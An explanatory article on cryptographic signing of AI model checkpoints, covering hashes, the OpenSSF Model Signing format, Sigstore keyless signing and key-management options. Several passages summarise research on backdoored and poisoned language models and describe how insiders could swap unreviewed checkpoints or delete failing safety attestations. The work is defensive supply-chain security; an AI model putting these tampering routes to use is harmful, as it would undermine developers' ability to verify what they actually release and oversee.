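# Cryptographic signing of AI model checkpoints and the OpenSSF Model Signing specification

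## Checkpoints, hashes and signatures

Model signing means attaching a digital signature to the files of a trained machine-learning model. Anyone who receives the files can then check that no byte has changed since they were signed, and find out whose key made the signature. Software publishers have signed programs this way for decades, but the practice is new for AI models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) announced a common signature format on behalf of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body for the security of open-source software.

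Signing matters for safety because developers use tests of a particular set of files to decide whether to release a model. If someone later replaces those files, the test results are not evidence about the model people actually use.

### What a checkpoint contains

A checkpoint is the set of files saved from a model at one point in training. Nearly all of its size comes from the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Eight billion weights at two bytes each take up 16 gigabytes. The other files are much smaller. A configuration file gives the model's dimensions, and a tokenizer splits text into the units that the model processes. Many checkpoints also include a template for laying out a conversation, and some include program code.

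The small files can change what a model does while the weights stay as they were. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and metadata, and reports that partial signing, for instance of the weights alone, does not stop it. Signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs would prevent the attack by construction, though the paper finds this rare on open model hubs. The recommendation in CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) is accordingly to sign a manifest, a list of all the model's files with a hash of each. (CoSAI is the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project.)

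### Why reading the weights does not settle the matter

A programmer can read source code and notice a strange line, but can't check a model's weights this way, because benign and malicious further training both change the numbers slightly. Google calls a model an "uninspectable collection of weights" in its announcement of a stable model-signing library.

A mathematical result supports part of this pessimism. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains some trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, for certain training methods built on random features, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect, even given the architecture, weights and training data. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions. It shows that undetectable tampering is possible in some settings, but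 it does not cover how developers train large language models or establish how common such tampering could be.

Recent experiments are more encouraging. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered a word fragment of the trigger from the weights alone for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. The method worked less well on models built to evade it. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) reports that inspecting whole checkpoints can detect the edits it studied, including when current AI models do the inspecting. But a detector can find some altered models without being able to confirm that a model is unaltered. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, ran a scanner over 22 models, five of them backdoored. It flagged four of the five as backdoored and rated the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models. Tanveer claims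 only that the tool helps sort cases for further investigation.

People can sometimes tell whether a file contains something bad, but they generally can't be sure. Checking whether it is the same file that somebody examined earlier is easier and takes little computation.

### Hashes, digests and pinning

A cryptographic hash function takes an input of any length and produces a short, fixed-length output called a digest. The most common one in model signing is SHA-256, whose 256-bit digest is usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The Secure Hash Standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) requires that it be computationally infeasible both to find an input that produces a given digest and to find two different inputs that produce the same digest.

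Aalto University's *Extra*, a course page on hash functions, gives a small example. Here are the SHA-256 digests of one phrase with a capital and with a small initial letter:

```
Data structures and algorithms
c131186357151498f8757c045e13d7b1f980343218e45a39bb37ccd0e295b14b

data structures and algorithms
6174490c5ffbd68d0749391188e2a6b73a046f8d98c00028bf1aeb1db1bce001
```

The inputs differ by a single bit in one of their thirty bytes. Their digests agree in five of 64 positions, and two random strings would agree in about four. Changing one weight in a 16-gigabyte checkpoint alters the digest just as much.

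Collisions, meaning different inputs with the same digest, must exist because there are infinitely many inputs and only 2^256 digests, about 1.16 × 10^77. But they are very hard to find. According to Aalto's page, an even chance of finding one requires 4.0 × 10^38 random inputs. *Hashing*, a set of lecture notes, gives the example of seven billion people who each have 10,000 devices, with every device producing a million strings a second. In a thousand years, they would produce only about 10^30 strings.

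These figures assume that the hash function has no mathematical weakness, which proved false for some older functions. Researchers learned in the early 2000s to produce MD5 collisions within seconds, and they produced a SHA-1 collision in 2017. Nobody has published a collision for SHA-256. The lecture notes give an example of how a weak function can be exploited: Alice prepares many variants of a contract for $500 and of the same contract for $5 until one of each has the same digest, and then substitutes one for the other. A trainer could likewise use a weak function to prepare a harmless model and a harmful one with equal digests, submit the harmless one for testing, and then substitute the harmful one.

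Pinning puts the digest to work. Someone computes the digest d of a file F that they trust and writes it down. Later, anyone who is about to use a file F′ computes its digest and accepts the file only if

H(F′) = d.

Pinning needs no keys or outside authority, but the digest d must be kept somewhere safe. If it sits in the same folder as the file, whoever replaces the file can replace the digest too, which is why Aalto's page advises comparing a download with a digest from a reliable source. Protecting the digest is easy enough with one model and one server, but with hundreds of models and frequent new versions, somebody has to deliver each new digest by a route that an attacker cannot reach.

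### Keys, signatures and certificates

A digital signature moves the problem from many digests to one key. The signer generates a pair of mathematically linked keys. The private key stays secret and makes signatures. The public key can go to everyone, and checks them. As NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) sets out the process for the most common algorithms, the signer first computes the digest of the data and then combines it with the private key to produce the signature. The verifier computes the digest afresh from the files received, and feeds it, the signature and the public key into a verification algorithm, which either accepts or rejects:

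signature = Sign(private key, H(M))

Verify(public key, H(M′), signature) → accept or reject

RSA, one of the algorithms that NIST approves, can be illustrated with small numbers. Suppose the public key is (33, 3), the private key is (33, 7), and the checkpoint's digest is 5. The signer raises 5 to the 7th power and divides by 33, and the remainder, 14, is the signature. The verifier raises 14 to the 3rd power, divides by 33, and gets a remainder of 5, which matches the digest of the files on disk. If someone had swapped the files for others with digest 6, the calculation would still give 5, and the verifier would reject them. Real systems also pad the digest before signing, and their keys are much larger. Anyone can work out the private key from the public one when the numbers are this small, but real keys run to hundreds of digits, and nobody knows a practical way to do it for them with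 an ordinary computer.

This calculation does not establish who the signer is. NIST gives the example that anyone with a consistent key pair can sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States. The standard therefore separates verification, which is the calculation, from validation, which adds assurance that the key belongs to the supposed signer, that the signer has the private key, and that the public key is mathematically sound.

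A certificate is a short document that contains a public key and its owner's identity, signed by a certification authority, a party that has checked that identity. The verifier then needs to know only the authority's public key in advance. Cooper, Feldman and Witte (2018) point out in *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* that without an authority, the signer must get the public key to verifiers by some other trusted route. Sigstore, the signing system behind OpenSSF's tool, issues certificates that last only minutes and name a login identity. With any of these methods, the verifier still has to decide which names to accept, because a certificate can correctly name a signer the verifier has no reason to trust.

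### From the end of training to a running server

After a large developer finishes a training run, the checkpoint passes through at least six stages before the model answers its first user. Someone could swap or alter the checkpoint at each stage.

1. The training job writes the files to shared storage. Anyone with write access can change them before a digest exists, and every later check will then confirm the altered files. Google's account of model signing openly assumes that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.
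2. Evaluators copy the checkpoint and test it. Two copies now exist, and they can come apart. If the evaluators record the digest of the files they loaded, that digest identifies the reviewed checkpoint, the exact one on which the evaluations and the release decision rest. If they record only a version label, someone can later attach the label to other files.
3. An approver reads the results and permits the release. The approver sees a report and not 16 gigabytes of numbers, so the approval is tied to the reviewed checkpoint only if it states the digest.
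4. Engineers convert the model for serving, often by quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory. The output has new bytes and a new digest, so a comparison with the reviewed checkpoint fails even after an honest conversion. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) takes its title from this gap.
5. The converted files go into storage, either on a public hub or on the developer's own systems. Sharif, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, notes that an encrypted connection protects a download in transit and does nothing for the files afterwards.
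6. A server reads the files from disk into memory. An administrator of that server could replace them after an earlier check, and CoSAI therefore advises a further check just before loading.

CoSAI highlights the period between the end of training and publication, when "a malicious or compromised insider could have tampered with the model". It recommends signing the model as early as possible and again at publication. *Sentry* (2025) concludes that every step of the pipeline needs an integrity check. Google describes separate teams, sometimes separate companies, that train a base model, fine-tune it and build it into an application. Each fine-tuning produces a new checkpoint, which the old signature does not cover.

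### Four roles

The people and programs along this path fill four roles. The trainer runs the job that produces the checkpoint. The approver decides whether a checkpoint may go out. The key holder is whoever can cause a valid signature, by possessing the key or by controlling an account or an automated job that signs. The verifier, usually a program someone has configured, checks the files against a signature or a pinned digest before use.

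Established terminology divides the work a little differently. Cooper and colleagues name a developer, a signer and a verifier. Their signer manages the keys and also makes sure that only authorized code gets a signature, if necessary with the agreement of two or more trusted agents. It is better to keep these jobs separate, because approving a model requires a judgement about it, while holding a key only makes someone able to sign. NIST defines the owner of a key pair as the party authorized to use the private key, but "key holder" here means anyone able to use it, including a thief. OpenSSF observes that the team that trains a model is generally not the team that deploys it, but the cryptography allows one party to hold any or all of the four roles. An approver who also holds the key can sign something other than what the evaluators saw.

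### What a valid signature establishes

A valid signature shows that a particular key signed particular bytes and, with a certificate, whose key it was. It is not evidence that the checkpoint is safe or works well. A backdoored checkpoint signed by its trainer still verifies, and so does one that the developer later withdrew for failing a test. CoSAI acknowledges that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness.

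CoSAI also writes that verification assures users that they have the model "the Producer intended to release", and Google writes that signing at training and checking at every step guarantees that each user "can trust the model". Both claims hold only if the key holder signs only what the organization meant to release. Cooper and colleagues write more cautiously that the signature identifies who controlled the code when it was signed, and they list the signing of malicious code as a threat separate from theft of the key.

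### Distributed weights and closed weights

Most public material on model signing concerns distributed weights, which outsiders download. NVIDIA signs the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue. IBM gives users of its Granite models a command that checks the files against a named IBM identity, though it calls the feature experimental. In these cases the verifier is independent of the publisher. Users can choose the checking software, run it on their own machines and compare digests with other users. If a publisher secretly gave one customer a different model, the files on that customer's disk would be evidence of the substitution.

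Other models have closed weights, which only the developer's own servers load. Customers send and receive text, and have no file to hash. Sharif's draft states that no production system signs individual outputs in a way that binds them to a model version, so customers cannot verify the model from its answers either. Maruseac and colleagues recommend signing even models that stay in-house, but the verifier is then a program on the developer's servers, maintained by the developer's staff. Cooper and colleagues mention a related arrangement in ordinary software, where the component that checks a firmware update comes from the same company as the update, though the customer usually has the device. With closed weights, the developer controls the files, the machine, the checking program and the list of accepted keys. A signature can still protect against an intruder who has reached only the storage,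 or an employee who can write model files but cannot sign them or alter the check, but not against someone who can switch the check off.

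## How the OpenSSF format signs a model and how the tool checks it

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) works the same way whether the verifier is an outside customer or a program on the developer's own servers. Signing adds one small file, by default named `model.sig`, and leaves the model's own files untouched. The new file has several layers, one inside another:

```
Sigstore bundle
├─ verification material (a key, or certificates and a log entry)
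└─ DSSE envelope
   ├─ signature
   └─ in-toto statement
      ├─ subject: one digest for the whole model
      ├─ predicate type: the kind of statement this is
      └─ predicate: the manifest and the hashing settings
```

The reference software is a Python library called model-signing, with a command-line tool built on it. According to Sigstore's documentation page *model_signing.signing*, the signing function hashes the model, builds a statement from the resulting manifest, signs the statement and writes the result to disk.

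### The manifest and the statement

The tool first computes a digest of each file in the model's folder and pairs it with the file's path. The list of these pairs is the manifest. The default hash function is SHA-256, and the library also supports the newer BLAKE2 and BLAKE3.

Take a toy model of three files, each containing a single letter. The file `config.json` contains "a", `model.safetensors` (safetensors is a common format for weights) contains "b", and `tokenizer.json` contains "c". With each digest cut to its first eight characters, the manifest is:

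```
config.json          ca978112
model.safetensors    3e23e816
tokenizer.json       2e7d2c03
```

The manifest would be just as short if the weights took up 16 gigabytes.

Next, the tool puts the manifest into an in-toto statement. The in-toto project maintains a common format for signed claims about software. In in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, the subject is the set of artifacts that the claim is about, the predicate type identifies the kind of claim, and the predicate holds its content. OMS has its own predicate type, `model_signing/signature/v1.0`. In simplified form, the statement for the toy model is:

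```
{
  "subject": [{"name": "toy-model", "digest": {"sha256": R}}],
  "predicateType": "model_signing/signature/v1.0",
  "predicate": {
    "serialization": {"method": "files", "hash_type": "sha256"},
    "resources": [
      {"name": "config.json",       "digest": "ca978112..."},
      {"name": "model.safetensors", "digest": "3e23e816..."},
      {"name": "tokenizer.json",    "digest": "2e7d2c03..."}
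    ]
  }
}
```

R stands for the root digest, a single digest for the whole model.

Published accounts disagree about what the subject is. In the README for version 1.1.1 of Sigstore's *model-signing* (2025), the subjects are "a list of (file path, digest) pairs". But ralphbean writes in *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, on the project's issue tracker, that the subject is the model's root hash.

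The single root digest is almost certainly correct for version 1.1.1. According to Sigstore's *model_signing*, the reference documentation for that version, the predicate identifies all the components of the model. A developer's tutorial, hsiangjenli, in *[tutorial] Introduction to sigstore's model signing tool*, likewise has a list of resources in the predicate and a separate "global digest" for the model. The sentence in the README is probably a leftover. It already appeared in Sigstore's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*, a README from before version 1.0, when the project was still testing several formats. One of those formats listed every file as a subject, and another had a single root digest.

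That second test format also shows how to compute a root digest. The tool sorted the files by name, joined their digests end to end and hashed the result. For the toy model, with ‖ meaning "joined to", this gives

R = SHA-256(ca978112… ‖ 3e23e816… ‖ 2e7d2c03…).

An approver can quote a single value, the root digest, for the whole checkpoint. Red Hat's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*, the page for a preview build of the software, includes a command that prints the model's digest without signing anything.

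However, two people will get the same root digest only if they use the same settings. If only one of them leaves out the README file or uses BLAKE3, their digests will differ even though the model is identical. The rule above also uses file names only to order the files, so renaming `config.json` to `config.bak` would leave R unchanged, although the model might no longer load. The signed manifest contains the names, so a full verification would catch the renaming, but comparing root digests alone would not.

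### The envelope and the bundle

The tool puts the statement in a Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE), a general format for signed data. The envelope holds the statement, a label for its content type, and the signature. Before signing, the tool joins the label and the statement in a fixed encoding, so changing the label later invalidates the signature. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that the envelope is meant to keep the manifest and its signature in one file instead of two. The format allows several signatures, but the tool writes one.

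The outermost layer, the Sigstore bundle, adds the verification material. For a plain key pair, this is the public key. For a conventional certificate, it is the chain of certificates leading back to an authority. If the signer used Sigstore, it is a short-lived certificate and the details of a public log entry. The tool always writes a Sigstore bundle, even if the signer never contacted Sigstore's servers.

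An attacker who alters a model and signs it again can put a matching public key in the bundle. The verifier must therefore specify the expected key or identity, and the library has no fallback. Sigstore says that for verification "there are no sensible defaults that can be used".

### Why one separate signature covers every file

A signature written into the weights file would change that file and therefore its digest. Each model format would also need a place to put the signature, and every program that loads models would have to handle it. Maruseac and colleagues point out that a separate signature file lets people verify a model without modifying or repackaging it. It also lets OMS support any model format, since the tool treats a model as a folder of files.

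OMS uses a single signature over the whole manifest, so verification can detect files mixed from different versions of a model. If a publisher signed each file separately, someone could combine the new version's weights with the old version's tokenizer, and every file would have a valid signature even though nobody had tested the combination. Under OMS, this combination fails verification because it matches neither version's signed manifest.

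Packing the model into one archive and signing that would also prevent mixing. Red Hat gives several reasons against this. A good one is that a small device that needs only the weights would have to download the whole archive to check it. A weaker one is that any small change means signing everything again. OMS has the same problem, since a new configuration file changes the manifest and the publisher then needs a new signature. OMS could save some of the hashing, though. The standard signing function hashes the whole folder again, but a contributor has proposed reusing the old digests for files that the signer says are unchanged.

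Hash functions such as SHA-256 process a file piece by piece, so checking one signature over a large model doesn't require loading all of it into memory, contrary to what Red Hat writes. The OMS tool reads one megabyte at a time by default.

### Checking the toy model

To verify a model, the tool carries out these steps:

1. It reads the bundle and checks the signature over the statement against the key or identity that the verifier specified.
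2. It extracts the signed manifest from the statement.
3. It hashes the files on disk and builds a second manifest. Unless the verifier chooses other settings, it uses the ones in the signature file.
4. It compares the two manifests and rejects the model if they differ.

Here is what happens to the toy model after various changes:

| Change since signing | Signature over the statement | Comparison of the manifests | Outcome |
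|---|---|---|---|
| None | Valid | Identical | Accepted |
| Letter in `tokenizer.json` changed from "c" to "d" | Valid | 18ac3e73 instead of 2e7d2c03 | Rejected |
| `config.json` deleted | Valid | One entry missing | Rejected |
| `extra.py` added | Valid | One entry too many | Rejected |
| `tokenizer.json` changed and the manifest in `model.sig` edited to match | Invalid | Not reached | Rejected |

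In the three middle cases the signature is valid, and the tool detects the change by comparing manifests. Error messages can obscure this. When Red Hat signed a small IBM Granite model, deleted its `config.json` and ran the check again, the tool reported "Signature mismatch", although the signature had not changed. An engineer who sees this message should look for a missing or altered file before suspecting the key.

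Rejecting `extra.py` matters because an attacker might add a script that the loading program would run. But the tool cannot distinguish a malicious script from a user's text file of notes, so harmless additions also make verification fail. IBM tells users of its Granite models to check before verifying that they have not added, removed or modified any files.

### Ignored files and symbolic links

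Signers can exclude files from the manifest. According to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, exclusions are for files that don't affect the model's behaviour or that the signer won't distribute. By default, the tool skips only git files and folders, such as `.git` and `.gitattributes`. The manifest must also omit the signature file, because its digest can't be computed until the file is complete.

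If a signer excludes a folder, the signature doesn't cover anything in it, so an attacker can add or replace files there and the check will still succeed. The documentation gives the example of excluding `README.md`, which is usually harmless because only people read it. Excluding a folder of scripts or conversation templates would be more serious.

The verifier may not notice such an exclusion, because the tool can read the hashing settings from the signature file. A success message means that the files match under those settings. To check whether the signature covers a particular file, the verifier has to look for the file's name in the manifest.

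A symbolic link is a small file that points to another file, possibly outside the model's folder. By default, the library stops with an error when it finds one, but it follows links if the user allows them.

### Large files and partial checks

For large files, the library can also build the manifest by dividing each file into parts, called shards, and computing a digest for each one. The default shard size is one billion bytes, so a 16-gigabyte weights file produces 16 entries instead of one. This makes the manifest longer but lets a computer hash the shards in parallel. BLAKE3 already works in parallel, so the library ignores a request to shard when the user has chosen that algorithm. Sigstore mentions hashing individual tensors, the arrays of numbers that make up the weights, as a possible future option.

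OMS also allows part of a model to be checked, because each file has its own entry in the signed statement. A device that has only the weights can verify the statement's signature, hash the weights and compare the result with their entry. The tool's standard verification would reject the incomplete folder because it compares whole manifests, but a programmer can build a partial check using the library's hashing function, which accepts an explicit list of files.

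A partial check gives weaker assurance. If it covers only the three files in the toy model's manifest, it will accept the folder even after someone adds `extra.py`. If it covers only the weights, it is open to the attack through templates and metadata described in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, even though the publisher signed the whole release.

### Versions so far

*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of the tool on 4 April 2025, after about a year of development. The developers had tried several predicate formats and kept one for the release, which caused compatibility problems for some early users who had already started signing with one of the others. Mihai Maruseac, who leads the project and now works at OpenAI, gave this account on OpenSSF's podcast in July 2026.

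This experience was one reason to write down the format separately from the tool, so that future releases could stay compatible with old signatures. Maruseac gave another: the existing tool is in Python, but people who package models in containers may prefer software in Go, and those who need high performance may prefer C++ or Rust. With a separate specification, both groups can write their own tools and run the same conformance tests. OpenSSF announced the resulting specification, OMS, on 25 June 2025.

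Version 1.1 of the tool followed in October 2025, and the package index dates version 1.1.1 to 10 October. The main addition was support for hardware security devices that hold a signing key. The index still labels the package "Alpha", but the documentation calls the hashing and signing interfaces stable and backwards compatible.

Neither version 1.2 nor version 2 had come out when Maruseac spoke in July 2026. He expected version 1.2 "soon", with features from outside contributors, and gave no date for version 2. Another goal of the project is to sign datasets and the instruction files that AI agents use. He expected this to require little new code, mainly a different predicate, because these are also collections of files.

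### Which metadata the signature covers

The statement that the tool signs today contains file names, digests and hashing settings, but has no fields for the training data, evaluation results or model version. In a 2025 article, Red Hat says the format lets the signer embed any metadata, including the model version and the hardware used. The format has room for this, but in the README for version 1.1.1 Sigstore still lists model card information as something to add "in the future". (A model card is a document that describes a model and how it performs.) Maruseac and colleagues similarly list training data sources, model version, hardware and compliance attributes as plans, and say that a section for custom annotations awaits support. CoSAI describes signed attestations of provenance (where a model came from and how its developers made it) as an aim for future releases.

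A model card stored as a file in the model's folder gets a digest unless the signer excludes it. A valid signature then shows that nobody has changed the card's text since signing. But the tool doesn't interpret that text, so it can't enforce a rule based on the card, such as "accept only version 3 or later".

A valid signature does not prevent an attacker from substituting an old release for a new one. Suppose a publisher signs version 2 of a model, finds a dangerous fault in it and signs a corrected version 3. An attacker who can write to a server's storage could restore the version 2 files and their original signature. The tool would accept the model because the key is correct and the manifests match. To prevent this, the verifier needs information from outside the signature, such as a pinned root digest or a list of withdrawn releases.

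The statement contains no evaluation results either, so the link to the reviewed checkpoint also depends on a digest recorded elsewhere. Including the results in the signed statement would make the link easier to check but would not guarantee that they are correct. CoSAI advises users to decide first whether they trust the identity behind a claim, and to trust that identity less if the claim turns out to be false.

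### Many attestations and the plan for version 2

Version 2 is meant to support attestations, which are signed statements that a named party makes about an artifact. For example, a party might attest that a model achieved a certain score on a test, or that model B is a quantized copy of model A. In the current format, each signature file holds a single predicate, so every further attestation needs its own file. Maruseac expects a model that goes through a long chain of steps to end up with a few weight files and tens of signature and attestation files.

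ralphbean traces how they would accumulate around a small model. The producer signs it and adds two attestations, one about how it built the model and one listing its components. A public hub signs the files it received (Hugging Face does not yet offer this). A company then downloads the model, and its security team adds a signature and a summary of what it verified. The company's internal registry signs the model as well, and a quality team attaches its test results. By the end, eight signature and attestation files accompany two model files.

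ralphbean proposes putting them all into one text file, `model.sigstore.jsonl`, in which every line is a complete Sigstore bundle. All the bundles would have the same subject, the model's root digest, and a new attestation would simply go on a new line.

The weakness of this design is that somebody can delete a line without invalidating the remaining signatures, because each signature covers only its own statement, not the whole file. For example, if the quality team appends a result showing that the model failed a safety test, an employee who wants to deploy the model anyway could remove that line. Maruseac acknowledges this problem and adds that some tools will not understand every type of predicate in the file.

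How much a deletion matters depends on the trust policy. ralphbean describes a production system that loads a model only if it has the right attestations from the security and quality teams. If the policy requires a passing result, the employee can't get a model accepted by deleting a failing one, and deleting a passing one only blocks the model. If the policy only rejects models that have warnings, deleting the warning is enough to get the model accepted. Keeping the attestations in a single file solves the problem of clutter, but separate files would be no safer from deletion, since a file is as easy to delete as a line.

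A signature over the complete set of attestations would expose a deletion, but it would also become invalid as soon as anyone legitimately added an attestation. ralphbean points out that if the producer's signature covers some of the attestations, a company that later drops one of them must drop the producer's signature too. For models in container registries, ralphbean recommends storing each attestation as a separate object linked to the model. New attestations then leave the model's digest unchanged, though someone with sufficient access could still remove one.

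In July 2026 the project had not yet settled on a format. Maruseac said that version 2 could not come out until the project chose one, and that the new version would still have to accept existing signatures.

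## Keys, certificates and Sigstore identities

Before the OMS tool compares any files, it checks the signature against a key or identity that the verifier has chosen to accept. Maruseac and colleagues list bare keys, self-signed certificates, certificates from a company's own authority, and keyless signing through a public or private Sigstore instance as signing options. The tool can also use a key stored in a hardware device. The manifest is the same in every case, but the options differ in who could have made the signature and how much work follows if signing credentials are stolen.

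| Option | A valid signature ties the model to | The verifier needs beforehand | After a loss | After a theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare key | A key pair | The public key | The signer must deliver a new public key to every verifier | The thief can sign until every verifier drops the old key |
| Self-signed certificate | A key pair and a name the signer chose | The certificate | As for a bare key | As for a bare key |
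| Company authority | A name the authority has checked | The authority's root certificate | The authority certifies a new key, and verifiers change nothing | The thief can sign until verifiers learn that the certificate is withdrawn |
| Hardware key | The same as for a key or certificate kept in a file | The public key or root certificate | The same as for a key or certificate kept in a file | An intruder can use the key but normally can't copy it |
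| Keyless signing | A login account and the provider that runs it | The account name, the provider and Sigstore's public keys | The provider restores the account, and verifiers change nothing | The thief can sign until the owner regains the account |

### Bare keys and self-signed certificates

With a bare key, nothing in the signature links the key to an organization, so verifiers can only judge whose key it is by how they got it. Red Hat, for example, has customers download its product signing keys from its customer portal to check its products and the Granite models.

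A self-signed certificate adds a name to the key, but the signer chooses that name, so anyone can make a certificate with the name "IBM". The verifier therefore needs a copy of the genuine certificate in advance, as with a bare key. Red Hat warns that many organizations' security policies discourage self-signed certificates.

If the publisher loses the private key, old signatures still verify, but verifiers need a new public key before they can check signatures on new models. Theft is worse, because a signature made with a bare key contains no trustworthy date. If a thief copies the key in March, verifiers can't tell a signature the thief makes in April from one the publisher made in January. Verifiers who stop trusting the key must therefore reject the publisher's own signatures too. The publisher then has to sign every model again and distribute the new signatures and public key to users.

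### Company certificate authorities

A company with its own certificate authority can give verifiers one root certificate and then certify as many signing keys as it needs. Verifiers don't have to do anything when the company replaces a lost key, because the new certificate chains to the same root.

This convenience can make the trust policy too broad. In Maruseac and colleagues' example, the verifier supplies the signature file and the root certificate but no expected name. This check can show that someone certified by the company signed the model, but not that the model team did. If the same authority also certifies keys for other teams, the company would do better to set up a separate authority for models or to also check the name in the certificate.

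Certificate authorities normally deal with key theft by publishing a list of withdrawn certificates. The example command has no input for such a list either, so a company that relies on revocation should test whether its verifiers reject a withdrawn certificate.

### Hardware keys

PKCS#11 is a standard interface that programs use to access hardware security devices. The device signs internally, so the private key doesn't have to leave it, and someone who copies the server's disk doesn't get the key.

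An intruder who controls the signing server may still be able to use a key held on a hardware device. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) lets the signer put the device's PIN in the key's address or in a separate file. If the intruder finds the PIN, they can have the device sign any model. They lose this ability when the company shuts them out, which is the main advantage over a key in a file, but signatures already made remain valid.

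The verifier can't tell whether a key is stored in hardware, because the signer exports the public key from the device and the verifier uses the same command as for any other public key. Outsiders therefore have to trust a publisher's claim to use hardware keys. Hardware can also make losing a key more likely, because a key that nobody can copy is lost when the device fails, unless the company arranged a backup.

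### Keyless signing, step by step

Newman, Meyers and Torres-Arias (2022), in *Sigstore: Software Signing for Everybody*, proposed a way to spare developers the work of looking after keys. Their design ties signatures to login accounts that developers already have, uses a new key for each signing session, and records both identities and signatures in public logs. The model-signing tool uses this method by default. It works as follows:

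1. The signer logs in to an identity provider, a service that runs accounts, such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft. The provider returns a token, a short signed message that states which account logged in. The protocol is OpenID Connect, which also lies behind the "Sign in with Google" button on many websites.
2. The signing tool generates a key pair in memory. According to Sigstore's *Security model*, the private key never reaches the disk, and Sigstore's servers never receive it.
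3. The tool sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token, issues a certificate that joins the key to the account's name, and enters the certificate in a public log. The certificate is valid for roughly ten minutes, according to a guide by the vendor Evertrust.
4. The tool signs the OMS statement with the private key, which it can then discard.
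5. The tool sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's log of signatures, and receives a proof that the log contains the new entry. It stores the proof with the certificate in `model.sig`.

Verification may happen years after the certificate has expired. According to Sigstore's *Threat Model*, the verifier obtains the public keys of Fulcio and Rekor, confirms that Fulcio issued the certificate to the expected account, and looks for the certificate in Fulcio's log. The verifier then checks the signature with the key in the certificate, and confirms the Rekor entry and the signing time.

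If the certificate was valid from 14:00 to 14:10 and the signed time is 14:03, the signature is still valid in 2030. If someone recovered the private key and used it at 15:00, the signed time would fall outside that period and the verifier would reject the signature.

The verifier has to specify the identity provider as well as the account name, because a careless or malicious provider could issue a token for an email address that belongs to someone else. Sigstore notes that Fulcio accepts a valid token from a trusted provider as sufficient proof that the signer owns the account.

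### The Rekor log

Rekor arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, a structure that condenses a whole log into one digest, called the root. In simplified form, the root of a log with four entries a, b, c and d is

root = H( H(H(a) ‖ H(b)) ‖ H(H(c) ‖ H(d)) ).

Rekor can prove that c is in the log by supplying only H(d) and the combined digest of a and b. The verifier hashes c, combines the result with these digests to compute the root, and checks that it matches the root Rekor has signed. Each doubling of the log adds one digest to the proof, so a proof for a log with a billion entries requires only about 30 digests.

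If the operator later altered or deleted c, the new tree would be inconsistent with the old root, and anyone who had kept that root could show it. A dishonest operator might instead give different logs to different people. To detect this, independent monitors compare the roots they have received.

The time of signing needs separate evidence, because the tree only shows the order in which entries arrived. In the original version of Rekor, the server signs a timestamp for each entry, so a compromised server could give a false time and make a signature from an expired certificate appear valid. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced a redesigned log that no longer returns signed timestamps. Signers get them from a separate timestamp authority, so an attacker who controls only the log can't choose the time.

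The move to version 2 has been slower than planned. The announcement said that ordinary users would switch automatically after a few months, but Sigstore later decided to keep its public service on version 1 by default. It wanted to avoid breaking existing software now and possibly again when the industry adopts signatures that can withstand quantum computers. Version 2 is running, and projects can opt in.

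With either version, a verified entry shows that someone signed a particular statement using a certificate for a particular account, and the timestamp shows when. The entry does not show whether anyone reviewed the model, and Sigstore says that a signature does not guarantee that the signer should have made it.

The logged time of a signature can sometimes rule out approval. If the log dates a signature to Tuesday and the evaluators finished on Thursday, the signature can't represent approval based on their finished results. A signature from Friday would be consistent with approval, but also with someone signing a different checkpoint without reading the results.

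### IBM's Granite models

IBM tells users of its Granite models to check for a signature from `Granite.Preview@ibm.com`, with IBM's own login service as the identity provider. The address identifies a mailbox rather than a person. A valid signature shows that the login service authenticated this account when a person or program signed the model. IBM does not say who can log in to the account.

With a shared account, a publisher such as IBM can change who has access when an employee leaves, and users can keep checking for the same address. But outsiders can't tell which employee signed a model, or whether one person could do it alone. IBM may be able to identify the signer from its internal login records, but the signature doesn't contain those records.

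IBM also controls the account's identity provider. An administrator of that provider might be able to issue a token for the Granite mailbox without knowing its password, and Fulcio would have no basis for rejecting the token. Sigstore warns that whoever compromises an identity provider can sign anything that its accounts are trusted to sign.

IBM does not control the logs, however. The Granite command specifies no private Sigstore instance, so the tool uses the public one. If someone used the Granite account to sign a special version of a model for one customer, the signature would pass verification only with a public log entry, which IBM could not delete. An outsider who found the entry could ask which model it referred to.

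### Identities of automated jobs

Many companies have an automated job build and publish their software, and such a job can also sign models. The job logs in as itself. If it runs on GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, the account name in the certificate has this form (without the web address at the start):

```
octo-org/octo-automation/.github/workflows/oidc.yml@refs/heads/main
```

This identifies an organization, a repository, the file with the job's instructions, and the branch that the file came from. The key holder is anyone who can change that file on that branch, or who can start the job and choose its input. If the job signs whatever folder it finds at a given storage location, anyone who can write to that location also decides what it signs.

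*Security model and considerations*, from PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, describes a valid signature as proof of access to the signing identity. It adds that signing is no substitute for limiting who can trigger the publishing job.

A job identity can provide some evidence of review, which a mailbox identity can't. A company could write the job to sign a model only if its digest is on a list of reviewed checkpoints, whereas someone logged in to a mailbox can sign any file. But the account name contains the location of the job's instructions, not their content. If an employee deletes the line that checks the list, the job will sign unreviewed models under the same name, and a verifier who checks only the name won't notice.

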